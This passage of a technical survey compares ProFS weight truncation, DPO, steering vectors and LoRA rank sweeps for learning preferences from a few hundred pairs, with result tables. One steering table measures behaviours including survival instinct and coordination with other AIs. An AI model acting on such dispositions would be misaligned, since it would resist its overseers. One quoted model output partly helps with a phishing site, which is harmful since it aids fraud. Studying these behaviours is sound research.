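The analogy is loose because the toxic directions are on the input side of $W$ in the derivation, but the edit deletes them from the output side.

It is also unclear whether an SVD removes more noise than averaging. Suppose every toxic text differs from its partner by the same vector plus random noise, and each of the vector's 1,024 coordinates is a tenth as large as the noise in a single difference. The table compares the estimated direction of this vector with the true one, using Green and Romanov's formula for the SVD and a direct calculation for the average difference.

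| Pairs | SVD, any labels | Average, all labels right | Average, 20% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 300 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 500 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.64 |

*Squared cosine of the angle to the true direction; 1 is perfect.*

The average of the differences is slightly more accurate than the SVD when the labels are right, but the SVD is better when many labels are wrong, because differences from mislabeled pairs cancel those from correctly labeled pairs in the average.

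If the vector's coordinates are as large as the noise, every method reaches at least 0.94 with only 50 pairs. Toxicity seems closer to this easy case, since Uppaal and colleagues found that 50 pairs gave nearly the same subspace as 500. If so, DPO should also have a usable direction at 50 pairs, and its small effect would need another explanation.

### Results on toxicity

To measure toxicity, Uppaal and colleagues gave each model prompts known to provoke toxic continuations and scored the output with a classifier. Their DPO runs used $\beta=0.1$ and ended when the validation loss stopped improving. For the larger models, they used LoRA at rank 64. They therefore compared truncation with early-stopped DPO and did not train any model until the loss was low.

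| Pairs | ProFS toxicity | DPO toxicity | ProFS perplexity | DPO perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0% | 48.0% | 29.7 | 29.7 |
| 5 | 40.7% | 47.9% | 31.2 | 29.7 |
| 50 | 30.6% | 47.4% | 31.4 | 29.8 |
| 100 | 28.6% | 46.1% | 32.4 | 29.7 |
| 500 | 26.8% | 37.6% | 32.5 | 29.8 |
| 1,000 | 26.6% | 37.6% | 32.3 | 29.8 |

*GPT-2 medium, averages over three random samples of pairs.*

The difference at 50 and 100 pairs is far larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was about 3 points. ProFS increases perplexity somewhat, while DPO barely increases it.

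This task suits truncation unusually well. The non-toxic texts come from Wikipedia, and a program generated the toxic ones by pushing a language model towards toxic output. Most pairs therefore share one strong difference, swearing, which almost guarantees that the signal lies in the top directions. ProFS also protects a direction, $\mu$, that comes from Wikipedia text, and the perplexity test uses Wikipedia text too.

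Preference pairs may not be necessary for finding toxic directions. Uppaal and colleagues also tested Toxification Reversal, an earlier method that uses no pairs and instead finds toxic directions in the attention blocks by running the model with special prompts. Toxicity was 27.9% with this method and 26.8% with ProFS, which used 500 pairs.

The choice of layers mattered more than the number of pairs. With 500 pairs, editing layers 10 to 20 gave a toxicity of 32.0%, while editing all 24 gave 49.8%, slightly worse than no edit. Editing only layers 1 to 10 raised toxicity to 74.6%. Someone with 50 pairs would still need to find the right layers, and any prompts they score to do so are extra data.

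Uppaal and colleagues also tested ProFS and DPO on preferences beyond toxicity, using 500 pairs from HH-Golden, a general preference dataset in which GPT-4 wrote the preferred responses. They applied both methods to Mistral 7B and asked GPT-4o mini to compare the outputs with those of the original model. ProFS won 78.2% of comparisons and DPO won 74.1%. With independent samples, it would take roughly 860 prompts per method for that gap to reach two standard errors.

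On a dataset of safety preferences, the model edited with ProFS beat the unedited model in all 19 categories, with win rates from 56% for mental manipulation to 88% for cybersecurity. But one example makes the judging look doubtful. Asked how to build a phishing site, the edited model wrote that you can't, then that you can try and will "probably succeed", and finally that you will probably get caught. The judge preferred this to the unedited model's answer, which was about encryption.

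Two groups have since retested ProFS. In *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) scored the edited models that Uppaal and colleagues had released. ProFS cut toxicity by 55% in GPT-2 medium, which is the most widely reported result, but by only 31% in Mistral 7B, 27% in a fine-tuned version of Mistral and 17% in GPT-J.

Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, ran ProFS on newer models with 500 pairs and compared it with DPO on 2,000:

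| Model | Toxicity: original | DPO | ProFS | Perplexity: original | DPO | ProFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 45.2% | 39.2% | 31.7% | 10.6 | 11.3 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 46.9% | 29.2% | 22.7% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.7% | 27.5% | 29.6% | 9.7 | 10.7 | 11.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.4% | 29.1% | 23.1% | 15.8 | 15.2 | 18.8 |

ProFS was less toxic than DPO on three of the four models with a quarter of the data. On a second, multilingual set of prompts, each method was less toxic on two models, so ProFS's advantage in toxicity replicates reasonably well. But ProFS had higher perplexity than DPO every time, and its text scored lower for fluency.

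### Deletion is a larger move than a gradient step

An SVD determines directions but not how far to move along them. ProFS removes the entire component along each direction it selects. If a layer's output for some text has a component of 3 along a toxic direction, the edit reduces it to 0, while a gradient step might reduce it to 2.9. The comparison at 50 pairs therefore varies both the direction and the size of the update at once.

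For a rough comparison of sizes, suppose a matrix spreads its entries evenly over 1,024 output directions. Deleting two of them changes the matrix by $\sqrt{2/1024}$, or 4.4% of its Frobenius norm. Adam moves each weight by about the learning rate at each step, so 100 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ would change a weight of size 0.05 by about 0.2% at most. These settings are only illustrative, but a short run on 50 pairs could easily move the weights in the right direction and still change them far less than deletion does.

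The perplexities are consistent with this explanation. DPO left GPT-2's perplexity between 29.7 and 29.8 at every sample size, so it could have changed the model much more before raising perplexity as much as ProFS did. A lower $\beta$, a higher learning rate or more passes through the data might have closed part of the gap.

Singh and colleagues show that size matters even when the directions stay the same. They look for directions in a different way, from gradients instead of differences. For each toxic token that a model generates, they take the gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to the final hidden state $h$, and then keep the top SVD directions of these gradients. While the model is running, they replace $h$ with

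$$h-\beta\,UU^\top h$$

where $\beta$ is here the fraction of the subspace that they remove. At $\beta=1$ this is full truncation. In Mistral 7B, toxicity fell steadily as $\beta$ rose, while perplexity stayed near its original level until about 0.7 and then climbed sharply. They settled on 0.5, which means that removing half of the component was a better compromise than removing it all.

The choice of directions also matters, because a big change to the weights does not by itself make a model less toxic. Duan and colleagues deleted random directions from the same matrices, using the same number as in their own method. Toxicity hardly changed in any of the four models (45.2% to 46.2% in Qwen3-8B, for example), although perplexity rose by 0.7 to 3.2 points.

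None of these comparisons between ProFS and DPO tests whether an update in DPO's direction would work as well as the ProFS edit if it were just as large. To test this, one could rescale the first DPO gradient to the size of the ProFS edit, or plot toxicity against perplexity for both methods at many strengths.

Studies of steering, which changes activations instead of weights, already use such controls. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) rescales its low-rank vectors to the length of the average difference, so that rank does not change the size of the intervention. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) varies the number of DPO steps and uses fluency and coherence filters to limit side effects.

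### Why flipped labels make no difference

Uppaal and colleagues also reversed the labels of some of their 500 pairs and reran both methods. The last two columns show the share of its effect that DPO kept and the share it would have kept if it had only averaged the pairs, as it does in its first step.

| Labels reversed | ProFS toxicity | DPO toxicity | DPO effect kept | Effect kept under averaging |
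|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.8% | 37.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 26.5% | 42.1% | 57% | 80% |
| 20% | 26.7% | 44.6% | 33% | 60% |
| 30% | 26.8% | 45.8% | 21% | 40% |
| 40% | 27.3% | 48.0% | 0% | 20% |
| 50% | 28.2% | 51.4% | below 0% | 0% |

DPO lost its effect faster than averaging would predict. This would be expected if DPO had started to fit individual wrong labels, but it is weak evidence for that cause because toxicity need not fall in proportion to the size of the update.

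Reversing pairs barely affected ProFS, because its SVD directions, like those of PCR, don't depend on the order within a pair. The labels do affect $\mu$, because ProFS averages only the texts marked as non-toxic. But the toxic and non-toxic averages point in almost the same direction, so the effect is small.

Uppaal and colleagues call this robustness to label noise, but it would be more accurate to say that ProFS ignores which text in each pair was preferred. If annotators preferred the toxic texts and labelled every pair accordingly, ProFS would still make the model less toxic. Information about what people want enters when someone decides that toxicity should be removed, then chooses $k$ and the layers by checking whether the model became less toxic.

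PCR is different because, after choosing its directions, it would fit a regression to the labels to decide which way and how far to move along each one. If half the labels were reversed at random, it would return almost no update, as it should, because the labels would contain no information.

Using the labels this way need not make the method much less robust. Suppose 300 pairs all differ clearly along one direction and 40% of the labels are wrong. A majority vote would choose the wrong sign in about one of every 4,000 such samples. 300 noisy labels are plenty for fitting two directions instead of seven billion weights.

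Deletion removes everything a layer writes along a direction, whether positive or negative. It can ignore sign in the case of toxicity only because losing both seems to do little harm. Sign can matter a great deal inside the model. In Qwen3-0.6B, for example, Duan and colleagues found vectors in the MLP blocks that promote ordinary tokens when their activation is positive and swear words when it is negative. If the preference were for shorter answers, deleting the length direction would interfere with the model's control of length, and there is no reason to expect that answers would become shorter.

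Duan and colleagues improve on ProFS by using a list of bad words to choose which directions to remove. They found that with 500 pairs, the top direction matched toxic words mainly in the middle layers. In the last layer of Qwen3-0.6B, it matched words like "Conference" and "Broadcasting". Their method, GloSS, collects the top directions from all layers, scores each by how many of its closest tokens are on the list, builds one shared subspace from the high-scoring ones, and deletes that subspace from the MLP blocks.

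In Qwen3-8B, GloSS had a toxicity of 25.3% and a perplexity of 11.4. Removing the scoring step worsened both, to 29.8% and 15.2. As in some of the regression examples, the useful direction is not among the strongest, so a few words of outside knowledge help more than a better threshold could. Few preferences other than avoiding swearing have a word list to supply that knowledge.

### Adding a direction instead of deleting one

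Steering methods depend on the sign of the direction they use. They add a vector to the hidden representation at some layer while the model runs, and usually leave the weights unchanged. The simplest vector is the mean activation of the preferred responses minus that of the rejected ones. Every label affects this vector, and a mislabeled pair contributes its difference with the wrong sign.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared this average with the top principal component of the differences. They tested both on a 7-billion-weight Llama chat model with multiple-choice questions about seven behaviors:

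| Behavior | Accuracy with average difference | Accuracy with top component |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 80% | 32% |
| Coordination with other AIs | 74% | 48% |
| Refusal | 90% | 64% |
| Corrigibility | 90% | 68% |
| One-boxing | 64% | 48% |
| Survival instinct | 64% | 58% |
| Wealth seeking | 62% | 56% |

For corrigibility, a plot showed that the preferred and rejected answers differed along a direction nearly perpendicular to the top component, so the strongest variation in these pairs had little to do with the behavior.

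This does not carry over directly to ProFS, because the two methods treat the average difference $\bar t$ differently. Im and Li note that their component is undefined when all the differences are identical. That is true only of a PCA that subtracts the average difference first, and so throws away exactly what the labels identify. ProFS removes $\mu$ but keeps $\bar t$. If $t_i$ is the difference in pair $i$, the two matrices are related by

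$$\frac1n\sum_it_it_i^\top=\text{covariance}+\bar t\,\bar t^\top$$

If the pairs' differences have a strong common direction, the last term dominates and the top direction of an SVD like the one in ProFS is close to the average difference, up to sign. If the common direction is weak, the top direction depends mainly on the covariance and may miss the preference altogether.

*Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) prevents the subtraction from removing the shared direction by reversing half of its 4,000 pairs of slow and fast reasoning before the PCA. The average difference is then close to zero, so subtracting it leaves the shared direction in the covariance. The method uses the labels only afterwards, to decide which sign of the direction corresponds to "fast".

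Vector length also confounds Im and Li's comparison. They scaled the top component to length one and tried multipliers up to 3, while the average difference kept its natural length. They report that a third vector, from a classifier, pointed in nearly the same direction as the average difference for corrigibility but was much shorter and had less effect. The top component may likewise have been too short, in addition to pointing the wrong way.

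Steering can work with very few pairs. *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2025) used the average difference from 100 pairs of better and worse answers to math or coding problems. On GSM8K, a test of school math, accuracy rose from 72% to 82% for Llama 8B and from 45% to 53% for Mistral 7B. La Cava and Tagarelli rejected deletion for these pairs because the two answers often differ in only a few key tokens, and removing that difference would probably disrupt the model.

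They also trained DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 pairs. Steering matched or beat the best of these runs on GSM8K for all five models. The largest relative gain was 29%, for Mistral. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic because they come from the best settings in a grid search.

The results depended heavily on the strength of the steering. La Cava and Tagarelli rescaled the vector to the length of the average activation for preferred answers and multiplied it by a coefficient. Coefficients of 0.6 to 0.8 worked well for some models, but Mistral and the smallest Llama were already getting worse at 0.4 to 0.6, and a coefficient of 1 was too high for every model. A developer who has found a direction from 100 pairs therefore still needs held-out data to choose the coefficient.

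Two further results suggest that adding pairs improves steering less and less, and that DPO helps little at this scale. In *VSPO* (2026), the quality of a steering vector for expertise rose quickly at first and had begun to level off by 100 to 150 pairs. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) applied DPO to a small model already trained to write sonnets by supervised learning. The model's score for overlap with reference sonnets, about 42, rose by 0.19 with 97 pairs and by 0.28 with 65. With 325 pairs built from only 65 prompts, the best checkpoint was the one from before DPO began. Several pairs from one prompt evidently help less than the same number from different prompts.

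A steering vector can also be trained on the labels. *YaPO* (2026) describes an earlier method, BiPO, that learns a single vector with a loss similar to DPO's while the model's weights stay frozen. In a model of width 4,096, BiPO fits 4,096 numbers, or about 14 per pair with 300 pairs. It is much closer to label-using truncation than LoRA is, though its direction comes from training rather than from an SVD.

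*MetaSteer* (2026) treats DPO as roughly a shift of the hidden state along one fixed direction, but notes that this holds at best locally and that the direction may differ between pairs. A fixed shift also cannot depend on the prompt. If annotators want short answers to simple questions and long answers to hard ones, a vector that makes every answer shorter will be wrong for the hard questions.

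## What LoRA rank and full fine-tuning studies show

Accuracy after training on a few hundred pairs should fall as the LoRA rank rises if a low rank protects against noisy labels, as truncation does in regression, and should rise if a low rank mainly limits what the model can learn. A clean test would run DPO on the same 300 pairs at several ranks, tune the learning rate at each rank, and repeat every run with different random seeds. None of the closest studies reports a DPO rank sweep on 100 to 1,000 pairs.

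### Ranks 4 to 64 on 750 preference triplets

The closest match in data size comes from a text encoder, a model that turns a text into a vector and doesn't generate anything. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, wanted the vectors of two statements to be close when the same person would endorse both. Each training example is a triplet: an opinion $a$, a statement $p$ with the same stance in different words, and a statement $n$ with much the same words but the opposite stance. The loss is the logistic loss of DPO with a different margin:

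$$m=\cos(a,p)-\cos(a,n)$$

This margin can't exceed 2, so the loss can't fall below 0.13 and the margins can't grow forever, as they can in DPO.

Blair and colleagues trained the encoder sentence-T5-XL with LoRA on the query and value matrices of its attention blocks. They made one pass through 750 triplets, in 46 steps of 16 triplets each. They then tested how often the encoder correctly predicted which of two statements a participant in an online deliberation would favor, and averaged the results over 11 datasets that they had not used for training.

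| Rank | Mean accuracy | First step relative to rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 65.2% | 0 |
| 4 | 67.6% | 0.25 |
| 8 | 68.3% | 0.5 |
| 16 | 68.7% | 1 |
| 32 | 67.1% | 2 |
| 64 | 63.8% | 4 |

At rank 64, the trained encoder did worse than the untuned one. Blair and colleagues attribute this to variance. They say the higher ranks have more free parameters than 750 triplets can constrain, and the extra capacity overwrites what the encoder learned in pretraining. The sweep used a single seed, but the drop is large compared with the standard deviation of 0.2 points across five runs at rank 16.

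The last column of the table, which is calculated rather than measured, suggests that the whole curve could be just an ordinary learning-rate curve, with steps that are slightly too small at rank 4 and much too large at rank 64. LoRA multiplies $BA$ by $\alpha/r$, and $BA$ is a sum of $r$ terms that all have the same expected size after the first step. With a fixed $\alpha$, the update is therefore proportional to the average of the terms, and its expected size doesn't depend on the rank. Blair and colleagues set $\alpha=3r$, which cancels the division by $r$, so the update grows with the rank. At the same learning rate, the first step at rank 64 then moves the encoder about four times as far along the gradient as the first step at rank 16.

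A side experiment fits this explanation. Blair and colleagues also trained on easier triplets, in which the statement with the right stance shares the opinion's wording. The same grid search then gave rank 64, 2,000 triplets and a tenth of the learning rate. The product of rank, learning rate and number of steps, a rough measure of total movement, is 0.092 for the setting at rank 16 and 0.100 for the one at rank 64, assuming batches of 16 in both. Some of that agreement must be luck, since neighboring learning rates in the grid were 2.5 to 4 times apart.

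Some evidence also supports Blair and colleagues' explanation. Their original grid included rank 64 at lower learning rates, and rank 16 still did best on the validation data. But the full grid has 100 combinations, so near ties are likely, and they don't report how close rank 64 came.

Their experiment with wrong labels shows variance more directly. They swapped the preferred and rejected statements in a random share of the 750 triplets and trained at rank 16 with five seeds. When half the triplets are swapped, the labels contain no information, so almost any change in accuracy comes from fitting noise. After 46 steps on these labels, the encoder scored 65.6%, close to its untuned 65.2%. Wrong labels did reduce what it learned from the correct ones. With 30% swapped, accuracy was 67.8% instead of 68.6%, and on test triplets built like the training ones it fell from 80.0% to 64.1%. Repeating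 the half-swapped run at rank 64 would help show whether noise explains the fall to 63.8%.

Blair and colleagues also ran a rank sweep that is closer to real truncation. They froze the encoder and used participants' votes on one topic to fit a linear map from its vectors to $r$ dimensions, which discards everything else in the vectors. Across seven ranks from 1 to 100, accuracy rose to 77.6% at rank 20 and then leveled off, even though a rank-100 map has five times as many parameters as a rank-20 map. This is only weak evidence about small samples, because the datasets ranged from 846 triplets to 1.4 million. Replacing the linear map with a small nonlinear network lowered accuracy by 4.1 points, so the form of the model mattered more than its rank did above 20.

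At rank 20, about 50 labeled triplets on a topic were enough for the linear map to beat the LoRA-tuned encoder. The comparison gives the map an advantage, because the encoder wasn't trained on any votes on the topic.

### DPO with LoRA in over 300 runs

*A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues, 2024) lists adapter rank in its abstract among the factors to which alignment is sensitive, but it doesn't report results by rank. The study covers over 300 experiments on four models with 7 billion weights, with five seeds per setting. For DPO, Thakkar and colleagues tried ranks 8, 16 and 32 in a grid search, chose rank 16 on validation data and kept it. Each DPO run used 700 steps of 16 pairs, or 11,200 pairs, which is 37 times the size of a 300-pair dataset.

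The study does show that a low rank doesn't guarantee a safe update. Thakkar and colleagues ran DPO at rank 16 on the base version of Mistral-7B, using helpfulness pairs from BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers with safety labels. The model's toxicity score, on which higher is better, fell from 1.3 to −9.4. The same training at the same rank raised the instruction-tuned version's score from 1.3 to 2.2. The researchers suggest that the base model represents the reward too poorly for DPO to work.

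### Full fine-tuning and LoRA on larger datasets

The most careful comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning is Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, from September 2025. John Schulman and his colleagues trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512, tuning the learning rate separately for every condition. For supervised training, they made one pass over Tulu 3, an instruction-following dataset, and part of OpenThoughts 3, a reasoning dataset.

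High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning had nearly the same loss throughout. Lower-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, and those with the lowest ranks fell behind soonest. Thinking Machines Lab describe this as an adapter running out of capacity. In the smallest model tested, with 1 billion weights, high-rank LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and worse on the other, but they think these differences may be random variation.

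This is good evidence that a low rank causes bias once there is enough data, but much weaker evidence about variance. In a single pass, the model sees each example only once and has little chance to memorize it, so a high rank could hardly have done harm. A run on 300 pairs usually makes several passes, which gives the model more chance to memorize them.

mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* repeated the comparison with Qwen3-4B on only 6,400 supervised examples, and LoRA again matched full fine-tuning. Even that is 20 times as much data as 300 pairs, and each example supplies a whole answer to imitate instead of a single choice.

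LoRA did clearly worse than full fine-tuning in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*. Feng and Yang trained GPT-2, with 124 million weights, to detect whether two questions mean the same thing, making three passes over 283,011 labeled examples.

| Treatment | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89.24% |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 85.67% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 86.34% |
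| LoRA, rank 16 | 85.15% |

The learning rate is a likelier cause of the gap than low rank. If low rank were the cause, rank 16 should have come closest to full fine-tuning, but it came last. Feng and Yang set the learning rate four times as high for LoRA as for full fine-tuning, while Thinking Machines Lab found that the best ratio is about ten. The gap also narrowed with more training, from 2.9 points after three passes to 2.2 between the best supervised runs and 1.6 after a further stage of DPO on pairs made from the correct and incorrect labels. LoRA seems to have been learning slowly, and Feng and Yang blame optimization for the poor result at rank 16.

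Feng and Yang also trained every weight on just 2,830 examples for 40 passes, which is close to full gradient training. The training loss fell to 0.033, but the loss on held-out data was 0.770, worse than the 0.693 that a model would score by always answering 50%. Yet the trained model was right 78.7% of the time, so it had learned the task but become far too confident about its mistakes. The theory of logistic regression predicts this kind of damage from long training. They did not run LoRA on the 2,830 examples, so we can't tell whether a low rank would have prevented it.

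### Low rank in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, like preference training, gives the model very little information per answer compared with supervised learning. Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama-3.1-8B on math problems with a reward for correct answers, and LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, even at rank 1. The lab had expected this from comparing the amount of information in the rewards with the size of the adapter. About 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, at one bit per attempt, give 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for this model has 3 million parameters.

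The same count for preference pairs is even more lopsided. A label carries at most one bit. If 20% of labels are wrong, it carries

$$1-H(0.2)=0.28\ \text{bits}$$

about the true preference, where $H$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with that probability. Three hundred labels then carry about 83 bits. A rank-1 adapter for a 7-billion-weight model has over a million numbers, so a lack of capacity should not be a problem at any rank. By the same reasoning, though, the adapter has plenty of room to memorize every wrong label, so limited capacity is no protection against noise either.

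Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, measured how far training moves a model at different LoRA ranks. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and rewards those that score above the group's average. The team trained one model each from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 3 billion weights, for 300 steps on school math problems. They tested ranks from 4 to 128, using one seed and one learning rate.

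The KL divergence from the starting model grew with rank in all three models. At ranks of 64 and above it was roughly ten times what it was at ranks of 16 and below. Accuracy on new math problems followed no such pattern:

| Model | KL penalty in training | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | No | 76.0% | 77.5% | 77.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Yes | 77.3% | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 68.2% | 68.2% | 68.0% |
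| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 68.8% | 68.4% | 69.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | No | 48.2% | 49.1% | 52.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Yes | 48.6% | 50.4% | 46.4% |

The higher ranks may have moved more without gaining accuracy because they were fitting things that don't help on new problems, but step size could again be the cause. Rottman and colleagues derive a bound on the divergence that rises with rank, and the update in their derivation is $BA$ without the factor $\alpha/r$. If their experiments also let the update grow with rank, higher ranks took larger steps. With a fixed $\alpha$, Thinking Machines Lab found early learning curves so similar across ranks that they suspected a bug. A tenfold difference within 300 steps is hard to reconcile with that result.

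The bound is a rough guide because it applies to a single layer with a yes-or-no output and requires both LoRA matrices to start with random values, whereas $B$ normally starts at zero.

Rottman and colleagues also compared rank-16 LoRA with full fine-tuning on Gemma. Without a KL penalty, the reward collapsed to zero under full fine-tuning but stayed at nearly 4 under LoRA. They conclude that the low rank regularizes the model. That may be right, but if full fine-tuning needs about a tenth of LoRA's learning rate, using the same rate for both makes full fine-tuning much more likely to become unstable.

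### Adapters trained on one person's answers

The smallest datasets in these studies each come from one person. *Aplaud* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used 20 to 40 of a person's earlier answers to predict how they would answer new survey questions. The training is supervised and uses single answers rather than preference pairs, but the aim is to learn what one person thinks from very little data.

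One of their baselines trains a shared adapter on everyone's answers and then adds a separate LoRA adapter for each person. They varied the rank of the personal adapter on a survey about trust in science, with a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model:

| Rank of personal adapter | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1% | 45.3% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 52.8% |
| 4 | 75.5% | 53.6% |
| 16 | 76.1% | 66.2% |
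| 32 | 76.9% | 69.1% |
| 64 | 77.0% | 69.3% |
| 128 | 77.0% | 68.3% |

At rank 128, a personal adapter has about 300 million parameters, roughly 10 million for every answer it learns from. Yet accuracy didn't fall, and macro-F1, which gives rare answers the same weight as common ones, fell by one point. A variance penalty that grew with the number of parameters should have caused a much larger drop.

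The poor results at low rank look like bias, but they could also come from undertraining. With so few answers, training lasts only a handful of steps. A rank-1 adapter whose weights had barely changed would score close to the model with no adapter, as this one did.

Li and colleagues also varied the rank of the shared adapter in their own method, using a Mistral model and five surveys. Average accuracy was 61.9% at rank 8, 62.4% at 16, 62.1% at 32, 61.7% at 64 and 60.4% at 128. On the General Social Survey, accuracy fell from 50.7% at rank 8 to 44.6% at rank 128, but on trust in science it was slightly higher at 128 than at 8. They also reduced a second rank setting at the two lowest ranks, but varying that setting alone changed accuracy by at most about a point on any survey, so it can't explain the drop on the General Social Survey.

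Variance does appear when there is even less data. Li and colleagues cut each person's training answers to 10%, leaving two to four. Their personalized model then did worse than the shared adapter alone on both surveys they tested, scoring 63.3% against 65.2% on one and 69.1% against 72.1% on the other. With 20% of the answers, the two performed about equally. The method has very few parameters per person, but that didn't prevent overfitting to a handful of answers.

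### What else changes when the rank changes

Several of these disagreements result from settings that differ between ranks or between LoRA and full fine-tuning, most importantly the learning rate. Thinking Machines Lab compared the two methods on 14 models and found that LoRA's best learning rate was 9.8 times that of full fine-tuning. With less evidence, they suggest 15 times for runs under about 100 steps, which would include three passes through 300 pairs in batches of 16 (57 steps). Using full fine-tuning's learning rate would therefore train LoRA far too little. On clean data the undertraining would look like bias, and on noisy data it might look like protection from wrong labels.

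Whether one learning rate works for all ranks depends on how $\alpha$ is set. With $\alpha$ fixed at 32, the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512, although it was lower at rank 1. With $\alpha$ proportional to $r$, the best learning rate should fall as the rank rises, so comparing ranks at a single learning rate favors the rank whose best learning rate is closest to it.

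Thinking Machines Lab shows that under Adam, LoRA's settings reduce to two quantities. The product of $\alpha$, the initial size of $A$'s entries and $B$'s learning rate sets the size of the first updates. The initial size of $A$'s entries divided by $A$'s learning rate sets how many steps pass before $A$ has changed much. Two rank sweeps are comparable only if they treat both quantities the same way.

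On 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA lost more performance than full fine-tuning did as batches grew, and a higher rank didn't help. With 300 pairs, all the data could go into one batch. That would match the regression theory most closely, but it might also be where LoRA compares worst with full fine-tuning.

A short run may hide the difference between rank 4 and rank 256, because low-rank adapters fall behind only after they have learned a good deal. LoRA's effective learning rate also rises during a run, as the matrix $B$ grows from zero.

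The effect of a given LoRA rank depends on which layers are adapted. In Llama-3.1-8B, adapting only the MLP matrices at rank 128 worked clearly better than adapting only the attention matrices at rank 256, though both train about the same number of parameters (0.24 and 0.25 billion). Blair and colleagues adapted only query and value matrices, so the best rank in their sweep can't be carried over to a model with LoRA in every layer.

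### Why starting directions matter most at low rank

At the start of training, a LoRA update depends on its inputs only through the $r$ rows of $A$, which are random. In a matrix 4,096 columns wide, these rows capture on average $r/4096$ of the gradient's squared size, or 0.02% at rank 1 and 12.5% at rank 512. If every preference pair lost the same share, the effect would only be that of a lower learning rate, and raising the rate would compensate.

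In fact, the share depends on luck. Within one matrix, the squared size of a pair's gradient feature varies around its expected value by up to

$$\sqrt{2/r}$$

in relative terms, if the entries of $A$ are Gaussian. This is 141% at rank 1, 35% at rank 16 and 9% at rank 256. At rank 1 some pairs may thus have several times the influence they should, and others almost none. Adapting many matrices averages out the luck. If 224 matrices contributed equally and independently, the 141% would shrink to about 9%, which may help to explain why rank 1 works so well when LoRA covers every layer.

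Training can correct a poor initialization of $A$, but only slowly. With the usual initialization, a typical entry of $A$ in such a matrix has size 0.009. Adam moves each entry by about the learning rate per step. At $5\times10^{-5}$, the rate Thakkar and colleagues used for DPO, 57 steps move an entry by at most 0.003. A short run on 300 pairs therefore leaves the directions in $A$ mostly unchanged.

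The alternative is to choose the starting directions from data, for example by using the leading singular directions of the average gradient. Random rows capture $r/4096$ of the gradient, so a better choice can increase the captured share by at most a factor of $4096/r$, which is 4,096 at rank 1 and 8 at rank 512.

LoRA-DA, a 2025 method, chooses the initial directions by weighing bias and variance. Its objective has one term for how close the adapted model is to the ideal one and a second for the error that comes from having a finite sample. The second term matters a great deal with 300 noisy pairs, because the directions that look best in the sample partly reflect its noise, as sample components do in PCR.

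Li and colleagues provide the best evidence that good directions can make up for a small number of parameters. Their method computes the SVD of the shared adapter, $U\Sigma V^\top$, and freezes $U$ and $V$. For each person it then learns only how to reweight and mix those directions, plus a rank-one correction:

$$W_0+s\,U(\Sigma+C)V^\top+ab^\top$$

Each person has their own matrix $C$ and vectors $a$ and $b$, and $s$ is a fixed scale. A more compact version factors $C$ into two thin matrices.

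| Personal parameters | Share of model size | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 0.033% | 73.1% | 52.8% |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 4.24% | 77.0% | 68.3% |
| Shared directions, compact version | 0.038% | 79.4% | 72.5% |

All three build on a shared adapter, so they benefit from other people's answers. The compact version is close to a rank-1 adapter with a small addition. About 85% of its personal parameters are in the rank-1 correction, which can point in any direction, and the other 15% reweight and mix the shared directions. It has about as many parameters as rank-1 LoRA and was 6 points more accurate. The comparison slightly favors the compact version, because Li and colleagues tried several scales for the rank-1 correction and reported the best. Raising the correction from rank 1 to rank 8 lowered average accuracy across the five surveys by about a point.

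A team with 300 pairs might borrow directions in the same way from a larger preference dataset on a related topic. Unlike lowering the rank, this would add information that the 300 pairs don't contain.

At a higher rank, the starting point seems to matter less. Li and colleagues tested PiSSA, which starts with the largest singular directions of the pretrained weights, and MiLoRA, which starts with the smallest. With a Llama 2 model at rank 64, average accuracy over six datasets was 56.2% for PiSSA, 57.4% for MiLoRA and 56.4% for the usual random start. But neither method uses the training data to choose directions, so these results are little evidence of how much a data-aware start would help at rank 64.

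### Variance at high rank, bias at low rank, or neither

| Study | Model and training | Data | Ranks | Seeds | Effect of a higher rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blair and colleagues | Text encoder, logistic loss | 750 triplets | 4–64 | 1 | Best at 16, worse than untuned at 64 |
| Thakkar and colleagues | Four 7B models, DPO | 11,200 pairs | 8–32 | 5 in main runs | Not reported |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Llama 3 and Qwen3, supervised | Large instruction sets | 1–512 | Not stated | Keeps learning for longer |
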